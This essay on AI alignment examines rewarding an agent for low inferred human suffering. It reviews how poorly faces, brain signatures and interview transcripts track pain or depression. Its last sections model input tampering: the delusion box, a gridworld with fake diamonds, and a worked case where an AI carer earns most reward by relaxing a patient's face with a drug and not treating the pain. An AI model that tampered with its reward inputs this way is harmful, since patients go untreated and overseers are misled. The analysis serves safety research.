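# Fooling the welfare estimator: rewarding inferred human suffering and the ontology identification problem

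## What a welfare estimator is and why one would reward its output

A welfare estimator is a model that takes observations of a person, such as video of the face, recorded speech or typed messages, and estimates how well or badly that person is faring. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, developers could use this output as a training signal and reward a system whenever the estimate rises. The hope is that the system would learn to improve how people feel and would gain nothing by just changing their facial expressions. Whether this works depends on what information the estimator uses and what exactly its output represents.

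The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, which may change the state of the world, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Outside board games, the agent rarely has access to the whole state. It has an observation, such as a camera image, which depends on the state but leaves much of it out. A latent variable is a quantity that no observation contains and that has to be inferred. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually gets. Training raises the observed reward, and it serves the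 designers' purpose only as long as the intended reward rises too.

### A calm face or less pain

Suppose an AI carer looks after a patient recovering from surgery. It can talk to the patient, adjust the bed, call a nurse and give certain drugs. The patient may be in pain. The pain belongs to the state, but no camera records it; the camera records a face. One option for the developers is to reward the observation:

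$$R_t = c(O_t)$$

where $O_t$ is the image at time $t$ and $c$ scores how calm the face looks. Another is to reward an inferred state:

$$R_t = -\hat{p}(O_1, \dots, O_t)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is a welfare estimator's estimate of pain, given everything the sensors have delivered so far. Written out like this, the two designs are closer than they sound. Both rewards are functions of sensor data. The second has a model of the patient in the middle.

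Still, rewarding an estimate of welfare has an advantage over rewarding a calm face directly. A calm-face reward stops when the patient turns to the wall, and it is high when a stoical patient lies still and says nothing. An estimator can combine other evidence, such as a grimace from an hour ago, a reluctance to move the leg and the time since the last dose. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay on human social instincts, illustrates the general point with a spider. If a reward function reacts only to a spider in view, closing one's eyes works as well as getting away from it. Closing one's eyes doesn't work if the reward also responds to the belief that a spider is nearby. Byrnes thinks human sympathy also responds to beliefs, since it is unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering even when the friend is far away.

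People have built systems that learn from faces. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, had a reinforcement learner draw on its user's facial expressions because explicit ratings take effort to give. Jaques and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used facial feedback to improve a model that draws sketches, and argued that AI agents should have a built-in drive to obtain positive social reactions. A sketching program can affect a viewer's expression only through its sketches, but a carer with a drug cabinet could also change a patient's expression by drugging them.

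Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed taking the idea much further in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into superintelligent machines as their innate emotions. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, raised two objections. The first is that a recogniser may have learned some other concept that fits its training examples equally well, and so count a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile. Hibbard had already answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that any recogniser from the age of superintelligence would surpass human accuracy and would not mistake such pictures for smiles. The second objection holds even if the machine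 recognises human smiles perfectly, because a powerful enough machine could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

Rewarding an inferred state seems to address this second objection. A good enough model of a person would distinguish a fixed smile from happiness, provided it had the information needed to do so.

### Proposals to infer and serve inner states

Several people have since suggested that AI systems should model how humans feel and act on that model, often calling this empathy. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, argue that moral decisions require empathy. They distinguish cognitive empathy, accurately understanding another's emotional state, from emotional empathy, sharing that state. They regard cognitive empathy as the minimum a machine would need, and a welfare estimator is an attempt to provide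 it.

The best-known public version comes from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who in August 2025 called for AI with "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his reasoning that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He was still repeating and expanding the idea in 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it a simplified version of an approach he had long favoured, in which systems can act only towards set goals and within hard-wired guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists empathy among LeCun's examples of guardrails.

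These proposals address what an AI should care about. How it would find out what a person feels is a separate problem, and *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to it. The paper describes an "empathetic agent" that forms beliefs about the mental states of others, and so about their well-being. In one sketch, the agent disregards everything in the outside world except harm to a target person. It acts to bring the predicted distribution of that harm close to a preferred distribution, which favours low harm, and to reduce its own uncertainty about the harm. Apart from the goal of reducing uncertainty, this is nearly the second design for the carer. Da Costa and colleagues present it as a conceptual exercise, since nobody has yet built the agents it requires. They also warn that the estimate will depend on the agent's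 model of the person, and that empathy alone does not guarantee that the agent will treat the person well, because a good model of the victim also helps a manipulator.

Some simulation evidence supports that last warning. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent gave weight $1-\lambda$ to its own expected outcome and weight $\lambda$ to its partner's. At $\lambda = 0$, letting an agent learn to predict its partner did not produce cooperation. Agents cooperated when both gave strong weight to their partner's outcome, but when only one did, the other could exploit it. Modelling someone and giving weight to how they fare are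 therefore separate components. In the welfare-estimator design, the estimator supplies the modelling and the reward supplies the weight. The modelling was easier in the simulation, though, because the partner's outcomes came straight from a payoff table and no agent had to work out from a face or a voice how its partner was doing.

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, runs into this gap directly. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others. Kindness, in Hewson's definition, is a motivation to choose actions that maximise

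$$\sum_{j} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t} R^j(a^j_k)\right]$$

The formula adds up the rewards $R^j$ that every known individual $j$ can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$. But $R^j$ is itself a latent variable. Hewson proposes to estimate it by assuming that other people's reward functions resemble the model's own, and lists among the limitations the lack of any experiment and the unsolved problem of inferring others' reward functions.

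Kuhn and Chauhan (2026) use the same shortcut in *Artificial Empathy*, where they suggest that an AI can detect other agents by looking for systems that fit its own dynamics as an agent. Da Costa and colleagues also note that inference becomes much easier if one assumes that "you are like me". This assumption may be reasonable for inferring goals and plans, but it seems to offer little help to a carer that has no body and must estimate post-operative pain.

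### What the number might stand for

"How a person is faring" covers several things, and an estimator could target any of them.

Pain is a sensation, usually felt in part of the body, that typically accompanies injury or the threat of it. The unpleasantness of pain is how bad the sensation feels. The sensation can occur without the unpleasantness, as when some patients on morphine report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Suffering is distress of the person as a whole. Severe pain often causes it, as do grief and fear, but a runner can hurt badly in the last mile without suffering in this sense. Momentary mood is how someone feels overall at a given time, with or without a particular cause. Welfare over a life is how well things go for a person across the years, and philosophers disagree about whether it depends only on feelings or also on things like getting what one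 wants.

The choice of what to estimate changes what the carer should do. Physiotherapy after surgery hurts, so a carer rewarded for low estimated pain would have reason to skip it. Heavy sedation scores well on pain, unpleasantness and suffering, and only a measure of welfare over a longer period would count the lost weeks against it. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, expects that a powerful AI with sympathy as its only drive would maximise bliss by, for example, "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips".

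Hibbard saw part of this problem and wanted machines to weigh immediate gratification against long-term happiness. He also warned against rewarding average happiness, since the death of an unhappy person raises the average. Da Costa and colleagues point out that their agent may fail to protect people from harms they do not foresee but would certainly mind, because it adopts its estimate of the target person's own planning horizon.

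A precise definition does not settle the matter either. Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being at time $t$ as $\log P(d)$, the log evidence for the person's own model of the world given the data $d$ they have at that time. Roughly, well-being is high when events match what the model predicts. This is less odd than it sounds, because in their framework the model includes preferences as well as expectations. But an agent that maximised this quantity would be maximising the fit between a person and a model, and we would need a further argument to show that this fit is what anyone means by faring well.

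### From suffering to policy

In the carer's case the links run as follows:

suffering → signs → sensor readings → estimate → reward → policy

The patient's suffering produces signs: a grimace, a groan, a complaint, a faster pulse. Sensors pick up some of them. The estimator turns the readings into a number, the reward function turns that number into a reward, and training uses the rewards to shape a policy. The policy then chooses the carer's actions, which can affect any earlier step in this process. The carer can treat the pain, but it can also relax the patient's face, angle the camera away, or discourage complaints by telling the patient that people who complain go home later. An estimator on a nurse's monitor makes mistakes too, but when the estimator is part of a reward function, training pushes the policy towards whichever mistakes increase the reward.

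Yudkowsky's two objections to Hibbard also apply to any design of this kind. The policy might raise the estimate without helping the person, and the estimated variable might not refer to suffering.

Human sympathy gives some reason to take the first question seriously. According to Byrnes, sympathy responds to how another person seems to be doing, and because suffering is unpleasant to witness, it motivates people to help, but also to look away or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine.

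Even if nobody interferes with anything, an estimator might have learned to track a correlate of suffering, such as how much people complain or what a human viewer would conclude from the same video. Tracking the wrong quantity is independent of estimating a quantity inaccurately. A doctor who understands pain well can still misjudge a patient whose face cannot move, and an estimator can measure complaints accurately without measuring suffering.

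How exposed a design is to the first failure depends a good deal on whose estimate earns the reward. One possibility is an external estimator, a separate model that receives the camera feed and need not have any record of what the carer did. The other is the carer's own belief about the patient, which the carer keeps up to date from its past actions as well as its observations, because it needs both to plan. Say the carer injects something that slackens the facial muscles and does nothing for pain. An external estimator that receives only the video registers a calm face and lowers its estimate. For the carer's own belief, the injection is part of the evidence. If the drug makes a calm face equally likely with and without pain, then

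$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{calm face, injection}) = P(\text{pain} \mid \text{injection})$$

and the calm face carries no information. Since the drug does not touch the pain, the belief stays where it was before the injection, and a reward computed from it does not rise.

Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason not to corrupt them, because it would lose accurate information itself. That reason disappears if the two have different observations, which makes the net incentive to tamper stronger. This is the case for an external estimator with its own camera.

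Developers could narrow the difference by feeding the carer's action log to the external estimator. The estimator would then need to model how those actions affect a face, including actions its developers never anticipated. The carer's own belief already has to cover the effects of its planned actions. But that belief is a pattern of numbers inside a model, and rewarding "less pain" requires establishing which part of the pattern, if any, represents the patient's pain.

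## How well faces, speech and brain scans track suffering

An AI carer can learn about a patient's pain only from signs of it. Such signs often don't match how much a person is suffering, even when nobody has a reason to hide or fake anything. Researchers have measured the mismatch for faces, brain scans and transcribed speech. Each measurement needs a second source of information about how the person feels, usually what the person says, which is also imperfect.

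### Faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that faces reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It examined whether expressions are reliable, meaning that they usually appear when the emotion is present, and specific, meaning that they seldom appear otherwise. In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or photograph meant to evoke an emotion, ask them what they feel and code their facial movements. A meta-analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols, on which the review draws, pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

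Specificity is harder to judge, because few studies reported how often the expected face appeared without the emotion. Two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match give some idea. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to mark real happiness. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

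A later and much larger experiment had better results with faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) covers reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan, and reports that viewers' expressions predicted the average experience of each video "with remarkable accuracy". Individuals varied a great deal, though, and many expressions were subtler in Japan. Averaging over many viewers removes these individual differences, but a carer with a single patient has to deal with them.

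Pain is not one of Barrett's six emotions, but facial expressions also tracked it poorly in one experiment. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (Picard, Kunz and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 34 healthy volunteers. Each received 16 painful heat stimuli on the lower leg while a camera filmed their face inside a brain scanner. The temperature was set for each person and held constant, but expressions and pain ratings varied from trial to trial. Ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variance in expression. Thirteen of the 34 volunteers showed pain on their faces in a fifth or fewer of the painful trials.

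Constant heat makes this a hard test. When the heat rises, expressions and ratings generally rise together, so a face does carry information about large differences in pain. But consider what a calm face tells the carer about one of the thirteen. Suppose the patient grimaces in 20% of painful moments and never otherwise, and the carer starts out thinking pain is as likely as not. Then

$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{no grimace}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

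The patient's calm face lowers the probability that they are in pain from 50% to 44%. A reward for calm faces would nearly always count this patient as a success.

Adding a pulse monitor and a skin sensor may help less than hoped. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure or combination of measures that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. For instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same during anger.

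### Patients who cannot report

Automated pain assessment is most attractive for people who can't describe their pain, and nursing homes already use it. *Pain in people with dementia* draws on 2,125,022 assessments that staff made with an app called PainChek between 2018 and 2023. The assessments covered 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom who could not reliably report pain. Most of the app's score still comes from a human observer. Its AI component detects nine of the 42 indicators, all facial movements, and staff with two hours of training tick the other 33 on a checklist that includes sounds, movements and behaviour.

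To validate such a tool, researchers need something to compare it with. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, assessed 103 residents of US nursing homes with moderate to severe cognitive impairment, at rest and after movement. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey Pain Scale, an older checklist for observers, and neither knew the other's result. The raters agreed in 92.7% of cases of no pain but only 69.1% of cases of mild pain. Two of the five authors work for PainChek, but the larger limitation is that both tools may miss pain in residents who go quiet and still when they hurt, and these cases would count as agreement.

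Pain assessment tools are commonly validated against other observer scales. The scoping review *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (2025) lists several examples. Two small studies, of 40 and 34 people, compared an app called ePAT with the Abbey scale, and a study of 124 people compared two versions of one observer checklist with four others.

Hospital patients can often say how much pain they are in, which gives developers a better target to predict. *Real-Time Estimation of Numerical Rating Scale (NRS) Scores* (2026), a proof-of-concept study motivated by cancer pain, uses faces to predict patients' own numerical pain ratings. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* (Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues, 2026) tested a real-time system on 50 patients recovering from anaesthesia. The system tracks facial movements and apparent emotion, and it calibrates itself to each patient's baseline, which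 is a sensible way to handle differences between people.

Some of these systems predict well from cues other than the grimace. *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception* (2026), a review, describes a model for postoperative pain in which head posture and the positions of facial landmarks outperformed the standard facial movements. Head posture and landmark positions scored 0.85 to 0.96 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head posture after an operation may well depend on pain, but presumably also on where the wound is, how the pillows lie and how drowsy the patient is.

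### Brain scans and the "pain matrix"

A brain scanner is no practical sensor for a bedside carer, but brain activity is the obvious place to look for a sign closer to pain than a face is. The best-known attempt is the neurologic pain signature, or NPS, which Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, developed and tested in four studies with 114 healthy participants. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. The signature reduces a scan to one number:

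$$\text{NPS} = \sum_v w_v x_v$$

Here $x_v$ is the activity in a small cube of brain tissue $v$, and $w_v$ is its weight. The team fitted the weights on 20 people who rated the pain of heat applied to the forearm. The error in predicting the ratings of a person left out of the fitting averaged about one point on a nine-point scale, and predictions correlated with ratings at 0.74.

With the weights fixed, the team tested the signature on scans of 33 new people. It correctly classified 93% of painful conditions and 93% of non-painful ones. Another study recruited 40 people who had recently gone through a romantic breakup and still felt rejected. When they looked at a picture of their former partner, the signature exceeded the pain threshold in 27% of cases. It was more accurate when the team compared two scans of the same person, ranking heat as more painful than the picture for 95% of participants.

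A carer rewarded for reducing pain would also compare a patient's current state with that patient's earlier state. In the closest test of this, 21 people received painful heat before and during an infusion of remifentanil, a strong opioid. The signature correctly ranked the earlier scan as more painful 76% of the time. In the second study, every participant also had a higher reading for strong but painless warmth than for mild warmth, which is undesirable in a pain meter.

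The main objection to interpreting such activity as pain is that it may instead reflect salience, the capacity of a stimulus, such as a slammed door, to seize attention. Painful stimuli activate a set of regions often called the "pain matrix", including the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli* (2012) summarises an experiment by Mouraux and colleagues in which painful and non-painful stimuli activated similar regions. The strength of the response largely followed how salient people found the stimulus, whatever its type.

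*The “Pain Matrix” in Pain-Free Individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) reports brain scans of two people born unable to feel pain, which rule out the possibility that the non-painful stimuli hurt a little. A mutation disables a sodium channel in their peripheral nerves but leaves touch intact. They and four controls of similar age each received 24 sharp pokes to the back of the hand. Both groups reported about the same intensity of sensation, 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The controls also rated the pokes as painful, at 3.2 on average, while the two pain-free people felt no pain. Yet both pain-free people showed normal activation of regions that usually respond to painful stimuli, and their activity across the whole pain matrix did not differ significantly from the controls'.

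Two people is a very small sample, and a comparison of six people could easily miss a real difference, but two clear cases are enough to show that substantial activity in these regions can occur without pain. Pain can also occur without such activity. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who still felt and expressed pain, at times excessively, after losing much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides.

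Defenders of the NPS answer that these findings concern whole regions, whereas the signature is a precise pattern across and within regions. The same region can be active in both pain and surprise, but in different patterns. Salomons and colleagues measured activation in the usual regions and did not compute the signature. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015) reports that the signature distinguished pain from warmth, anticipation, recollection and images of a former partner in 90% to 100% of individuals. It also tracked reported pain more closely than it tracked the heat. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (2020) extends the result to pain and discomfort in the stomach, rectum and oesophagus, where the signature distinguished the unpleasant condition from the comparison condition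 with 87% to 100% accuracy.

This reply works against the crude version of the objection. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2019) sets out the harder version, which is that painless warmth and a photograph grab less attention than burning heat does. In the paper's first dataset, 14 people received painful laser pulses, electrical touches, flashes and tones, and the analysis used subsets of participants for whom pain and the alternative were equally salient. In the second, 51 people received laser pulses and touches matched for perceived intensity. Pattern classifiers could still tell pain from the matched alternatives. Other classifiers, using the same brain regions, could tell strong or salient stimuli from weak ones whether or not the stimuli hurt. The scans therefore contain information about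 pain, but it is mixed with information about salience, and a classifier trained only on painful stimuli paired with less salient ones may use either.

*Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* (Harrison, Hayen and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Wager, one of the signature's developers, tested the signature in 40 people. It rose when they breathed against a resistance, when they waited for the resistance to start, and when they tapped their thumb against their fingers. The first two results recurred in a second sample of 19 people. Neither experiment included pain, so they don't show how large these responses are compared with the response to pain. One part of the pattern, in the dorsal posterior insula, did not respond to any of the tasks and might help in building a more specific measure. But Harrison and colleagues conclude that such signatures measure bodily processes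 linked to pain and do not "measure pain" itself.

That distinction matters when pain changes and those processes do not. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebo treatments, which reduce reported pain, have very small effects on the NPS. They infer that placebos act mostly through other brain mechanisms. A sceptic could suspect instead that placebos partly change what people say about their pain. If the first reading is right, a carer rewarded for lowering NPS responses would get almost no credit for this relief. NPS measurements alone can't show which reading is right, because the NPS was itself fitted to pain reports.

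Picard and colleagues show even more plainly that it matters what a brain signature is trained to predict. They found that the NPS and three other pain-related signatures correlated at 0.07 or less with their volunteers' facial expressions. They then trained a new signature to predict facial expression, and its correlation reached 0.54. When painful heat produced no expression, the new signature's response was no higher than for painless warmth. Because it predicts whether a person's face will show pain, it misses the same patients that a camera does.

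### Depression in interview transcripts

Speech may be a richer source than a face, since a person can say what is wrong. DAIC-WOZ, a standard dataset for detecting depression from conversation, contains 189 interviews by an animated character called Ellie. A hidden human operator controls Ellie and chooses from 191 fixed prompts. The labels come from the PHQ-8, a short questionnaire in which people rate their own symptoms.

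Several groups had reported higher scores when their models received Ellie's prompts along with the answers, and they attributed the improvement to the useful context the questions gave. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected a different cause. They trained two kinds of classifier on 107 interviews and evaluated them on 35. Each kind had one version that received only the participant's words and another that received only Ellie's. They measured performance by the F1 score, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. F1 combines the share of actual cases a classifier finds with the share of the cases it flags that are correct.

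The versions given only Ellie's prompts did better than those given only the participants' answers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, scored 0.84 on the prompts and 0.72 on the answers. A graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in, scored 0.88 and 0.85. With 35 interviews, the second gap amounts to a single interview, so the ranking matters less than the fact that the models could score this well without the participants' answers.

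This happens because Ellie asks many people whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression and asks follow-up questions if they say yes, so the follow-ups reveal the answer. In one interview, the graph network used only four of Ellie's questions, including whether the participant still went to therapy, but not the question about the diagnosis itself. When Burdisso and colleagues gave the transformer only the second half of each interview, which contains the personal questions, it still scored 0.84. With only the first half, it scored 0.60.

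Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two more collections of interviews in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. E-DAIC has the same format as DAIC-WOZ, but its interviewer is fully automatic. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, whom clinicians had diagnosed as depressed or not. Its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The table gives average F1 scores.

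| Interviews | Classifier | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Transformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Transformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Transformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Transformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
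| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The Italian result is the most surprising, because a near-silent interviewer should reveal little. The graph network had focused on prompts about family, work and how the past week had gone. The test-set rows are less clear-cut. Researchers use a development set to choose between versions of a model, which inflates the scores on that set, and keep a test set for afterwards. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the transformer did much worse with the interviewer's words than with the participant's. So the shortcut is common, but it doesn't always give better scores than the participant's words, and it can stop helping on new interviews from the same source.

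Dropping the interviewer's turns is an easy fix, but noticing the problem took a deliberate experiment because the contaminated models had looked more accurate. The flaw would matter more in a carer than in a research dataset, because a carer asks the questions itself. If its estimator had learned this shortcut, its estimate of depression could fall because the carer had stopped asking about therapy.

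### Self-report and other labels

Most of the studies above test their measures against people's own accounts, partly because only the person having an experience has access to it, and no instrument reading is better evidence of it than what that person says. *Pain Perception in Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome* cites a well-known clinical definition by McCaffrey and Pasero, on which pain is "whatever the experiencing person says it is". *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* (2026), a review, accordingly describes rating scales, on which patients mark or say how much it hurts, as the usual "gold standard" for pain.

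The definition can't be literally true, because people sometimes say nothing about their pain or say something untrue, though it is good advice to a doctor tempted to disbelieve a patient. A stoical patient may give a three to a pain that someone else would call a seven. Patients who fear addiction, or who think complaining will keep them in hospital, have a reason to understate their pain, and other patients overstate theirs. Burdisso and colleagues note that answers on clinical scales also vary with the patient's emotional state and relationship with the clinician. Barrett and colleagues add that some people have an emotion without being aware of it, and others have alexithymia, which is difficulty putting feelings into words.

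Infants, people with advanced dementia and barely conscious patients may be unable to report how they feel. Their silence is not evidence of comfort, and it leaves researchers without self-report, the one measure they use to check the others.

A pain score does not measure suffering, even when the person reports their pain sincerely and exactly. Someone with weak pain can suffer a lot if they take it as a sign that their cancer has returned. An estimator trained on pain scores would still record a low score for them, such as a two.

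All this limits what training can achieve. The label in a training set may be a pain score, a questionnaire, a diagnosis or a nurse's checklist, and each of these is another sign of the person's condition. Write $S$ for the suffering, $L$ for the label and $B = L - S$ for the gap between them, assuming for simplicity that both fit on one scale. An estimator trained to minimise squared error on observations $X$ approaches

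$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid X] + \mathbb{E}[B \mid X]$$

With enough data, random errors in the labels average out, but systematic errors remain in the second term. If patients over eighty report two points less pain than they feel, a model that can tell age from a face will learn to subtract two points. This will improve its score on held-out data, because the held-out labels have the same gap. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the estimator better at reproducing the error.

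High accuracy against labels can therefore coexist with a wide range of accuracy about suffering. If an estimate correlates with the label at $r_{EL}$, and the label with suffering at $r_{LS}$, the correlation between estimate and suffering can lie anywhere in the interval

$$r_{EL}\,r_{LS} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{EL}^2)(1-r_{LS}^2)}$$

With an $r_{EL}$ as high as 0.9 and a hypothetical $r_{LS}$ of 0.6, $r_{ES}$ can be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about emotion research, where "accuracy" often means agreement between human judgements.

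The labels still carry some information about pain. When Wager and colleagues raised the heat or infused an opioid, reports and brain activity changed together, which would be unlikely if neither were related to pain. Such checks are most convincing when the measures have different weaknesses. For example, a patient's wish to go home may lower their pain score, but it has no obvious way of changing a scan in the same direction. However, these checks require participants who can speak, so an estimator for residents with advanced dementia has to generalize from people who could report their pain or learn from observers' guesses.

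## How an agent can change what the estimator sees

A carer can cause errors beyond those the estimator makes by itself. Input tampering means changing how the true state relates to what the reward mechanism receives, so that reward rises even though the task hasn't been done.

### The delusion box

The standard thought experiment comes from Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They split an agent's environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", and every observation passes through the box on its way to the agent. At each step the agent acts on the inner environment and also supplies a program $d_t$ for the box. If the inner environment sends $o^e_t$, the agent receives

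$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace its program with one that always shows a perfect score.

Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent. A reinforcement learner uses the box, because its reward arrives as part of the observation. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than $P$, and not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, once

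$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 needs to be only two-thirds sure. A goal-seeking agent uses the box to make the goal appear reached, if that is quicker than reaching it. An agent rewarded for correct predictions uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which gains from observations it could not predict, has no lasting use for the box, because its own program gives it no information about the outside world.

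*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The argument about the reinforcement learner needs little beyond the inequality, provided the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

The reinforcement learner also loses very little information, because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to block their own view of the environment. A carer that fools an external estimator's camera is like the reinforcement learner, since it can still see the patient.

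A programmable box around the sensors is contrived. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called for test environments where the box would be a natural part of the dynamics, such as a physics simulation in which an agent can alter the light around it. A hospital bed is similar because the carer can act on the face that the camera records.

### States, observations and a gridworld

Everitt and colleagues turn the thought experiment into a model that also covers partial and clumsy interference. The reward function has no access to the state $S_t$. It receives an observation

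$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ contains the features that matter for the task and $\Theta_t$ describes how those features show up in the observation. The agent's actions can influence both, which gives it two ways to affect its reward:

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to O_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$$

$$A_t \to \Theta_{t+1} \to O_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$$

The designers want the agent to use the upper path. A welfare estimator between $O$ and $R$ adds one step to each path but blocks neither.

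Their illustration is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds and is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Two tiles in the grid alter $\Theta$. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds, walking to the goal area and looking at it.

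Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement-learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. An instrumental goal, in their sense, is an event that the agent can cause and that raises its observed reward. They say "may" because a diagram of influences shows only that one variable could affect another. The agent has no incentive to tamper if honest work already earns the maximum reward, or if every available way of tampering lowers the observed reward. Whether the carer has this incentive therefore depends on how much reward it can get from honest work and from tampering.

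### Treating the pain or masking it

Say a patient is in pain with probability 0.6. People in pain grimace with probability 0.9, and people without pain with probability 0.1. The external estimator has all three numbers, receives one image and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{grimace}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93$$

$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{calm}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14$$

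The carer's reward is the negative of this estimate. As long as the carer does nothing, the estimator is as good as a single image allows, and its average estimate of 0.6 is correct.

Treatment cuts the probability of pain to 0.2. Grimaces then appear with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$, and the expected estimate is

$$0.26 \times 0.93 + 0.74 \times 0.14 \approx 0.35$$

If the agent masks pain with a drug that only relaxes the face, the probability of pain stays at 0.6. But the face is now always calm, so the estimate is always 0.14.

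| What the carer does | True probability of pain | Probability of a grimace | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Treats | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Cures the pain entirely | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Masks | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Treats and masks | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |

The carer chooses masking even though it is rewarded for low inferred pain, not for a calm face as such. Better treatment would not change its choice, because one pain-free patient in ten grimaces anyway, so even a complete cure earns less than masking. Once the face is slack, treatment earns nothing extra, and the carer will stop treating if drugs or nurses' time cost anything.

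When the estimator sees only a single image that can take two values, its estimate is a calm-face reward on a different scale. Inference can help only if the estimator has other evidence. The carer doesn't need to understand muscle relaxants or want to deceive anyone. If it happens to try both drugs during training, it gets more reward for masked patients and so masks more often.

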